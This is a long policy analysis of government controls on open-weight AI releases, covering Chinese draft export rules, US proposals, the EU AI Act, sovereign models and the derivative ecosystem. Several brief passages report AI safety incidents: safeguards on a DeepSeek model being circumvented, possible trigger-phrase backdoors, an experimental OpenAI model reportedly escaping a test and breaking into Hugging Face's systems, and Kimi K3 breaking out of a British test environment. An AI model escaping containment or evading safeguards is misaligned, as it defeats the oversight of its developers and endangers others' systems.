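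The security case is strongest for particular models with known weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The result applies only to the versions tested. It also measures help for criminals more than danger to an honest business, although a business should worry if an outsider can hijack its customer-service agent.

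Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. A developer could train a model to act normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and ordinary tests might miss this. Uren calls the House committees' account of such risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees investigated, told them it treats models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which seems sensible for American models too.

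Political censorship is better established. Chinese law requires developers to follow the Communist Party's line, and DeepSeek's answers on sensitive subjects reflect this. The bias matters a lot for teaching history but very little for sorting invoices. Users can try to train it out of open weights, but they may not find all of it.

Some lawmakers worry more about dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also sees Huawei's strategy in the way Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products around them. The comparison is only partly right, because Beijing can't switch off a model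 that an American company has already downloaded. But that company may have spent months adapting the model, and the next version could be closed or come with a worse licence.

American laboratories can object that distillation is unfair, since they may be competing with cheap copies of their own work. That is a better reason to punish the developer who used distillation than to forbid a hospital to use the resulting model.

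But a ban would deprive companies of cheap models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Brookings, a research institution, argues that bans invite retaliation and weaken domestic companies' incentive to innovate, and says that steep tariffs on Chinese electric cars have raised American prices. A ban could also hurt people defending against cyberattacks. According to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

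Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a compromise in which every model, whatever its origin, would have to pass safety tests before companies could sell or deploy it. A harsher essay, also in Just Security, proposes tests that include political alignment and argues that no Chinese model has come close to passing. Testing seems better than judging models by origin, because it would catch a dangerous American model and spare a harmless Chinese one. But if officials set a standard that no Chinese model could meet, the tests would amount to a ban on Chinese models.

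### When both countries impose limits

Chinese export limits and American import limits could together block a model that neither government meant to ban. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly considered letting foreigners use advanced models through the cloud but restricting downloads of the weights. American security officials prefer downloads, because using a Chinese company's servers sends data to China and running the weights in the United States doesn't. The table shows what would happen if both governments acted on these preferences.

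| How an American company gets the model | China restricts downloads | US bars Chinese servers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers in China | Open | Closed | Closed |
| New weights run in the US | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Older weights run in the US | Open | Open | Open |

American companies would be left with older models and whatever improvements outsiders could make to them. A Chinese developer could still give its newest weights to an American cloud company under a private contract, but would need an ordinary export licence under China's draft rules.

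If China kept publishing and the United States banned business use, Chinese companies, other countries and criminals would all have the newest weights, while law-abiding American companies would not. The ban would do little to limit misuse, but it could reduce dependence on China.

American and Chinese restrictions also make each other more likely. The House committees cited reports that Beijing might limit foreign access as a reason not to rely on Chinese models. An American ban would reduce what China gains from publishing. In the earlier invented example, a country with a one-month lead and a low risk of misuse gained 10 points from adoption and 4 points overall by publishing. If an American ban cut the adoption gain to 6, the country would gain nothing overall, and it would stop publishing if its lead were slightly longer.

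## What do other governments with their own models do?

Several governments besides China's and America's support their own AI models. In 2026, developers backed by the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and South Korea published their models' weights. None of these models is at the frontier, so releasing them doesn't show what a government would do with a leading one. South Korea may provide a better test, because it plans a much stronger model that officials already describe as a security asset.

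### The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland

The Emirates have two state-backed developers. One is the Technology Innovation Institute, owned by the Abu Dhabi government. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), the government opened the institute's Falcon 40B model to researchers and companies in May 2023, and its investment arm offered to back good ideas for using it. The institute announced two more Falcon models in January 2026 in *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026). It shares Falcon weights but only a small sample of the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

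The other developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, describes its model-building institute as central to the country's technology strategy. In September 2026, the university released six models called K2 Horizon, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active (MBZUAI, 2026). It published the weights, code and training data under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Its president, Eric Xing, said important technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it".

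The largest K2 Horizon model scores 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, against a median of 18 for comparable models (*Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). That is well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 and Claude Fable 5.2's 65, which appear to come from the same version of the index.

The Swiss consortium of two public universities and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) develops a model called Apertus. The latest version came out in July 2026, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). It is fully open under Apache 2.0. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

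MBZUAI and the Swiss consortium publish more than the weights, which are usually all that users need. This suggests that the governments, or at least the researchers they fund, value openness partly for its own sake. But full transparency may also be the best way for a weaker model to stand out, since customers who just want the most capable free model will choose a Chinese one.

### Mistral

France's Mistral is a private company. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has backed it since 2023, but most of its money has come from private investors.

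Mistral hasn't moved steadily toward either open or closed releases. In May 2025 it kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 closed, though business customers could run the model on their own machines (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). The motive was probably commercial, since Mistral launched a suite of business tools the same day. It then released the weights of its flagship, Large 3, which has 675 billion total parameters, under Apache 2.0 (The Decoder, *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*). Mistral Small 4 followed in March 2026, also under an Apache licence (Mistral AI, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). In April Mistral released Medium 3.5 with open weights under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence (Mistral AI, 2026, *Mistral Medium 3.5*).

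Mistral's Medium series went from closed to open between May 2025 and April 2026 as it improved. Mistral calls Medium 3.5 "frontier-class", but with Large 3 it aimed only to match other leading open models, which were behind the best closed ones.

### South Korea's tournament

The South Korean government runs a tournament for AI developers. It chose five teams in August 2025, subsidised their computing, data and recruitment, and has been eliminating the weakest in stages (Kan, Wang and Patel, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). The state funds the teams but doesn't own them, because they come from private companies. The teams proposed terms that would let other businesses use their models commercially (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). Kan and colleagues say the rules require contestants to open-source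 every technical component. The four teams still competing in July 2026 all published their newest models that month.

The best of these, Motif 3, came from a start-up with fewer than 30 staff and cost about $15 million in computing to develop. In August, before Artificial Analysis's index changed, it scored 47 on the index, ahead of the best American open models of the time. The leading closed models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3 had reached about 75% of frontier performance, short of the tournament's goal of 95%.

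The government has been strict about independence from foreign technology. It disqualified the internet company Naver for using image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen. In August it also eliminated Motif, despite its benchmark scores. Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers worried foreign investors might move Motif's technology abroad, and found this puzzling because the contest requires open release. The worry makes more sense if it was about the company's staff and unpublished know-how. China's draft export rules similarly treat a private transfer more strictly than a public release.

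The state has opened some of the data too. The law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) describes the release of 29 data sets, totaling about 1.56 trillion tokens, that the teams had built with public money. The aim was to let private developers benefit from that spending.

LG AI Research, one of the three remaining teams, may be closing its model as it improves. It published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, a 750-billion-parameter model. In November it offered the better version 2.5 through a free API, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. An LG team leader explained that people had found large models hard to try because they needed so much equipment. This is believable, since access was free and LG wanted feedback before the next evaluation. LG may still publish the weights of 2.5, and nothing in the report suggests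 that the government asked it to withhold them.

### A Korean frontier model

Officials started to doubt that the tournament was enough after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said in ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026) that companies and experts agreed the competition had changed, and that the existing programme was too small to respond. The government now plans a separate project from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). That is about ten times the tournament's whole budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that most of the state's money would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that participating companies would have to match the state's investment. The tournament will continue,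 though *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) found confusion about how the two programmes would divide the work.

According to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), Ryu called the planned model a national security and strategic asset. We would expect officials to talk this way if the prediction is right, and Ryu did so before the model existed. But he doesn't say in his published answers whether its weights will be public. He also said it would be unrealistic to compete as equals with the richest American companies, and set a goal of coming close to China's best open models.

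If South Korea's model only matches one that anyone can already download, publishing it gives away no lead, so an open release would be little evidence of how the government would treat a model that was ahead. A closed release would also be hard to interpret, because private investors will want a return, which they could earn more easily from hosted access. The government also wants the model for cyber defence. Newspim (2026) reports that the science minister told parliament the model should be good enough to respond to Mythos and would have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters. Officials might therefore keep it closed because they thought it dangerous, regardless of how it compared with other models.

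The terms of the project could help distinguish these motives. The government plans to invite bids once parliament approves the budget in December. If the terms forbade publication or restricted sales to foreigners, that would support the prediction much more than a company's own decision to sell access would.

South Korea is also building a model specifically for cybersecurity. MLex's *South Korea starts project to develop homegrown AI cybersecurity model* (2026) calls it "proprietary", but this may be a translation of a Korean word meaning independent of foreign developers, so the model may not be closed.

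### What the EU requires of open models

The European Union doesn't ban open-weight releases or require a licence for them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign companies that post weights online.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of these duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that reserve some commercial uses for a separate agreement, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify.

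A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
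| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

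How soon a model reaches the threshold depends on its design. The usual estimate of training compute, rearranged, gives the number of training tokens needed:

D = 10²⁵ / (6 × N)

The larger Apertus, which uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens. Mistral Large 3, with 41 billion active parameters, would need 41 trillion, and the largest K2 Horizon model would need 72 trillion. Apertus could therefore cross the threshold before the other two, even though K2 Horizon was designed to compete with leading open models and Apertus was not. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need only 16 trillion tokens, about half of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, so it is very probably over the threshold.

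Some of the duties are hard to apply to an open model, because its provider can't monitor how people use their copies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, acknowledges this. According to Özcan and colleagues, under the Code open developers should focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models. They add that Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code. The Code also excuses a company from protecting a closed model's weights if a more capable model's weights are already public, for much the same reason that the American AI Diffusion Rule did.

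Companies that adopt the Code's safety chapter promise not to release a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. The European rules could therefore lead a developer to keep its weights private even if no official forbids publication. But the developer makes the first judgement, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers decide on open releases without shared standards. They want release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable, with some weights available only to verified users.

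The Commission can go further and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 the Act has allowed it to fine providers that refuse. But this could stop a model from spreading only if the Commission acted before the weights were public.

### Why international export controls are slow

The EU also has a list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the bloc. National governments issue the licences, so France would decide on an application from Mistral. In 2024, the European Commission was completing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

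Most entries on the EU's export control list, and on Britain's, come from international agreements. The most relevant is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Members add items by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block a control that other members want to use against it.

Even without a hostile member, the process can take years. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control certain software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording covered their ordinary work, and members revised it in 2017. The American version didn't take effect until 2022. A compute threshold for AI models could be badly out of date after that long.

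Countries can move faster by acting alone or in small groups. In 2024 Britain and France added advanced quantum computers to their national export control lists without waiting for all Wassenaar members to agree. They could do the same with model weights, though a developer might then move to a country with looser rules.

Even if Wassenaar members added model weights to their control list, open releases might be exempt. The arrangement's rules exclude technology and software "in the public domain", and lawyers would have to settle whether that covers a first release, as they would under the similar American exclusion. Members could agree not to apply the exclusion to AI, but many of them have no frontier developer and benefit from free models. China, whose companies publish the best ones, isn't a member, so a Wassenaar control on open releases would restrict Mistral and the Korean teams but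 not the Chinese company that releases Kimi.

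## How would release controls change the open-source ecosystem?

If a government stopped releases of the most advanced open-weight models, most people who download models would notice nothing at first, because they mainly use small models and could keep the ones they had. The damage would build up over months at companies and public bodies that rely on regular releases of better models. Chinese developers release most of these models, and the American developers who might replace them are about three months behind.

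### From the developer to the user

The developer of an open model uploads the files to a repository, usually Hugging Face. Hosting firms copy them to their own servers and sell access. Others compress the model to fit smaller machines, or fine-tune it for a particular job, and upload the result as a new model, called a derivative. The final user may not know any of this. For example, a programmer using Cursor's Composer 2 is using a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but has no dealings with Moonshot.

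Amateurs and small groups do much of the work of compressing, adapting and redistributing models that large companies trained. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of the platform's downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Chinese developers also tend to license their models more permissively. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models and 29% of the American ones used one of two standard permissive licences.

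Counts of models built on Alibaba's Qwen vary widely. In March, Hugging Face put the number at more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448, with about 200 more appearing every day. Alibaba, which has an interest in using the broadest definition, told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000 and that people had downloaded its models 3 billion times in six months.

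Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* puts the share of Hugging Face derivatives built on Chinese models even higher, at roughly 70%. That looks too high for all derivatives ever made. The summer report counts 82,506 for Google, and its comparison of Qwen with Meta implies about 58,000 for Meta, so these two American companies together nearly match Qwen. The 70% may cover only recent derivatives.

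A model's size predicts whether release controls would affect it better than its nationality does. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). The size test in China's draft export rules starts at 2 trillion parameters, so it would cover only a small part of that 1%.

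But download counts understate the importance of large models. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a hosting firm can download a large one once and serve thousands of customers with it. Usage figures better reflect the importance of large hosted models. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026. In late 2024, Chinese open models had 1.2%.

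### Following a restriction down the chain

If the final Chinese rules dropped the promise of automatic licences for open releases, and officials then refused to let Moonshot publish its next model, companies already running Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it. The draft doesn't require anyone to stop using weights they have already downloaded (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

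Those weights would become outdated, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026. If nobody published a better open model for a year, the lag would grow to fifteen months. Users of open models usually move on much faster than that. Hugging Face found that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average.

Short of a refusal, Moonshot might get permission after a long review, publish a smaller or weakened model, or offer only hosted access. A two-month review would last longer than the period when a new model normally gets most of its attention. A smaller model would suit many people, especially since computer makers planned more than thirty laptops for autumn 2026 that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. A weakened model would mainly be a problem for people who need the missing capability, such as security teams.

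Replacing open weights with hosted access would change the ecosystem the most, because it removes everyone between the developer and the user. It also leaves the user's records with the provider. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the example of a federal judge who ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. A company that ran an open model on its own machines would keep control of its records unless a court ordered the company itself to hand them over.

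Hosting firms would no longer be able to offer the newest models. Any company with enough servers can now offer the same open weights, and the Manhattan Institute thinks this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Suppose that cost is $1 per million tokens. A host that charges $3 will lose customers to one that charges $1.20. If only the developer has the weights, it can charge $3 as long as customers think the new model is worth $1.80 more than the best open one at $1.20. Older open models would still limit prices, but less each month as they fell further behind.

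Moonshot's licence already restricts this competition somewhat, since large hosts need a separate agreement. The draft rules may restrict it further. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited by Shivam, expects compliance requirements to delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

If controls stopped a developer from releasing new weights, people who fine-tune its models would have to keep using an old one or switch to another developer's. Switching means repeating the training on the new model and testing the result, because fine-tuning alters the weights of one particular model and the improvements can't simply be copied to another. For a narrow task such as sorting documents, the old model may be good enough, since a fine-tuned older model can often match a better general one. A company that sells a coding agent would need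 a newer model sooner.

American open models would suffer too. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the summer report, most of those released in the first seven months of 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only compressed or converted to run on different chips.

Outside researchers would lose the chance to examine the newest models directly. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, the model still repeated Communist Party narratives, which showed that the bias was in the model and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Researchers can run some tests through hosted access. The consulting firm Booz Allen told coding models that the user worked for the US government, and three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code. But a hosting provider could notice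 such tests and change the model before anyone repeated them.

Safeguards on hosted models can also block legitimate research. When Hugging Face's security team investigated the July attack on the company's systems, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the team's requests for help, so the team used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

### How developers get round thresholds

Developers will adapt their releases to whatever limits a government sets. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave them a reason to publish model weights, because it covered only closed weights, including some trained abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this made open source an "escape hatch" for countries wanting to avoid American control.

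China's draft has a little of the same effect, since it would make publishing weights easier than giving them privately to one foreign customer.

The draft would also give developers reasons to do other things, some of which its drafters seem to have expected.

| What the developer does | What the draft would do about it |
|---|---|
| Publishes before the rule takes effect | Requires registration now, but leaves published weights free |
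| Keeps the model under 2 trillion parameters | Covers it anyway if it ranks in a global top ten |
| Publishes a small distilled model | Usually nothing, unless it ranks highly or used important data |
| Offers hosted access only | Nothing |
| Moves the company abroad | Treats a change to foreign control as a technology export |

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies have an incentive to release models early, but they can do this only with models that are nearly finished. Alibaba, for example, can't rush out the models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters that it is planning, because it hasn't trained them yet.

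Staying under 2 trillion parameters is more promising. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 sub-networks, of which it uses 16 at a time. If nearly all the parameters are in the sub-networks, the number that would fit under the limit is about

896 × (2 / 2.8) = 640

A version with 639 could still use 16 at a time, so running it would take about as much arithmetic as before. It would have less room to store facts, but might not be much worse at reasoning or coding.

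The top-ten test is meant to catch a model like this, and K3 was well inside the top ten on a major index when it came out. But a developer might escape both tests by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters and publishing the weights at launch, before anyone could rank it. Officials could close this gap by counting expected rankings or the developer's own test results. Otherwise, the rule would reward companies for publishing before outsiders have had time to test the model, when a government worried about safety should want that testing done first.

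Distillation would let a developer keep its best model private and publish a smaller one trained on the best model's outputs. The draft's thresholds apply to a model's own size, training compute and ability, so the smaller model would often fall below them. Alibaba could do this easily because it already publishes Qwen models in many sizes. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai have concentrated on large models in 2026 and would have to change their strategy.

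Moving abroad would probably help least. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that the registration rule applies when a foreign entity takes control of listed technology, even if no code crosses a border. The article gives Meta's attempt to buy Manus as the likely reason for the rule. A researcher could still leave China and start a new company, but the draft lists training methods as well as weights, so taking a covered method abroad could be an unlicensed export.

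Companies can still offer hosted access, which needs no licence and brings in money. The Indian Express thinks this is deliberate, because foreigners depend on a Chinese provider when they use a hosted model but not when they have the weights. The draft may therefore lead companies to close their best models even if no official tells them to.

### What Chinese companies did in 2026

In July, Graham Webster named two developments that would suggest Beijing was limiting open models. A laboratory that used to publish its best model might release a closed one instead, or open models might come with limits the government had required. By November, something like each had happened, though it isn't clear that the government was responsible for either.

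Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, soon after the draft rules appeared. The rules may not explain the decision, which returned Alibaba to its earlier practice. It had already kept its top model closed in the spring, months before the draft, and did not promise open weights for Qwen 3.8 until July.

Alibaba also has good commercial reasons to do this. Sharma describes the free Qwen models as a funnel into Alibaba's cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify roughly $17 billion a year of spending on infrastructure. With that much capacity to fill, Alibaba would want customers to rent its best model from Alibaba rather than from a competitor. Moonshot's revenue from hosted access, by contrast, reportedly tripled after it released K3, so publishing the weights seems to have worked as advertising.

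The best evidence against government pressure on Alibaba is that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November under the same interim rules. If officials had wanted to keep the largest models closed, they would have had as much reason to stop Moonshot. They may have treated Alibaba differently, or Alibaba may have become cautious while the rules were unsettled, but a business decision is a simpler explanation. Foreign sales won't show which explanation is right, because the draft rules allow hosted access for foreigners anyway.

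Official influence is more likely to have played a part in limiting the models' hacking abilities. Tencent removed some of these from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that can attack critical infrastructure, and the automatic licence for open releases doesn't cover banned technology. A developer that plans to publish a model therefore has a strong reason to remove abilities that might fall under the ban.

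The published draft is less likely to have caused Moonshot's change. The company opened hosted access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft came out, which left very little time to alter the model's training and test the result. Moonshot could have known about the rules in advance, since officials had reportedly consulted leading companies while preparing them. It could also have acted for its own reasons. American companies were restricting their best hacking models, and K3 had embarrassed Moonshot by breaking out of a British test environment.

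Z.ai's behaviour suggests that any government pressure was weak over the summer. The company attended the ministry's meetings about limiting foreign access, yet in August it published GLM-5.3, which became the best open model at hacking. It carried out security reviews first and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. If the government had already required developers to weaken such models, it would hardly have allowed this release.

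Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a reason unrelated to licences. He said that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and soon their knowledge of biology, would reach the point where they could do real harm. Companies can believe this and also want to please regulators. In early November China's planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. If those standards limit the capabilities of published models, it will be much easier to distinguish government requirements from companies' own choices.

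### Who would fill the gap?

Few American companies train large open models from scratch. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. The main American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Amazon added another, Ergo, in December.

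By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing and American ones kept up their pace, users would wait until about March 2027 for an American model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a fairly small loss, but the American pace might slow without Chinese releases, because American developers learn from them and often build on them.

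American companies might also lose interest in releasing open models. Some of them do so partly because Chinese competitors do. Without that competition, a company with a strong open model might charge for the next one. Nvidia is the least likely to, because it makes its money from chips and benefits when more people run models. In March it set up the Nemotron Coalition, in which developers including Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and the Indian company Sarvam pool data, research and computing to build open frontier models.

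The Manhattan Institute wants a more dependable supply of American open models. It says developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-off events that they can't plan around. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. These laboratories also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models.

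Under the institute's proposal, any laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would need to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratory's best products not to reveal its secrets. The institute admits that the range of models that meet all three conditions is narrow.

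If Chinese export controls kept the best Chinese models closed, an American model could be a year behind the frontier and still be the best one available to download. Without such controls, it would have to be within a few months of the frontier, where the safety and business objections to publishing are greatest. The controls would therefore make it easier for American developers to release the leading open-weight model when one was most needed.

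A weakness is that the laboratories could decline. Cooperation on security is useful to them, but a company that earns billions from hosted access might prefer to forgo the legal protection and keep its models closed. The schedule also conflicts with the safety evaluation, because a laboratory whose model failed would miss its release date, and developers who had planned around that date would be no better off than before.

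Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that American limits on open models probably wouldn't slow China and would instead send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a frontier model and may not be able to afford a closed one, so they will build on whatever open models are available.

The brief American controls on Fable and Mythos gave some support to this argument. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former US official, predicting that much of the world would, "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models". Lawfare points to three announcements that followed the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised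 a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

According to Lawfare, none of this was a coincidence. But large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai and Rio must have been working on theirs well before the order. At short notice, they could change only the release timing and the sales pitch. The episode shows that sellers saw distrust of American models as an opportunity, but it is weaker evidence of how many customers switched.

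If Washington restricted open models, users could switch to newer Chinese ones only as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them. If Beijing restricted them too, users would have to use older weights, pay for hosted access, or look to models from countries such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

### Countries that planned on open weights

Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can run and control themselves. Few can afford to build all of it, so open weights from abroad have been a shortcut. A ministry can download a model, train it on local languages and laws, and run it in a national data centre without asking a foreign company's permission.

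CNAS keeps an index of 139 such government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's creators, reports that developers have disclosed how they made 40 of these. Nineteen build on an existing open model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

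Several of the best-known national AI models use Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, as is a model by the Japanese laboratory Abeja that a Japanese government programme helped to fund. The same programme helped to fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which is based on DeepSeek.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which Vivek Chilukuri wrote shortly after China announced its draft rules in October, treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights and considers what that shift would mean for these plans. As written, the draft would not affect most of the plans, because DeepSeek has published no model above 2 trillion parameters and Alibaba offers many small ones. But a government that has planned years of work around Chinese models now risks having China interrupt the supply.

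Sharma argues that a country can keep the weights it has forever but depends on its supplier for the new ones it needs to keep up. Sharma considers this dependence weak for now. A ministry could still retrain on an American model next quarter, and Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese bases. Switching gets harder as a country trains more engineers and builds more software and fine-tuned models around one model family.

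A national AI system also needs hardware, so a country that has its own copy of the weights can still be drawn into a dispute over chips. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI project that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

Release controls could reduce some countries' access to models more than others'. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and China's draft promises members extra help with technology for training and capacity-building. Homeland Security News Wire observes that an institution able to distribute a resource can also ration it. If open releases became rarer, Beijing could offer weights to friendly governments under private licences, and countries would have to negotiate for models that anyone can download today.

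The governments with the most money have the best alternatives. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS could track for *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The Emirates and South Korea already train their own models. The Korean start-up Motif developed its latest model with about $15 million of computing, so a mid-sized country could probably afford something similar if it could find the staff, but that model would be well behind the frontier. Poorer countries would have to choose between ageing open-weight models and an American or Chinese hosted service that the provider's government could order shut down.

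## Would restricting releases reduce the dangers?

Withholding a frontier model's weights would probably keep its abilities from most criminals for several months, but from a rival state for less time. The delay would last longer if the developers of similar models withheld theirs too. Its value depends mainly on how much defenders can fix before a comparable model appears.

### Staying ahead and preventing misuse

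A government might restrict a release to stay ahead of rival states or to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists. The same measure can achieve one aim but not the other. If the US government kept an American model closed, Chinese spies could try to steal the weights, and Chinese developers could distil the model or build their own. A small criminal group has few of these options and would mostly have to wait for someone to publish a comparable model. Export controls also do little about domestic misuse, according to an essay in Just Security.

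Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this. Each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year the chances are

sophisticated adversaries: e^(−0.95) ≈ 39%

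ordinary defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

For opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other route, the chance is close to 100%. Commey chose the rates for illustration, but their order seems plausible. A restriction hinders unskilled criminals the most. The best argument against a restriction is that it can also hinder defenders more than it hinders a foreign intelligence service.

If a rival state already has an equally good model, withholding another one doesn't reduce what that state can do. A restriction could then help only by preventing misuse by others, and the government would have to weigh that benefit against what its own defenders would lose.

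### Marginal risk

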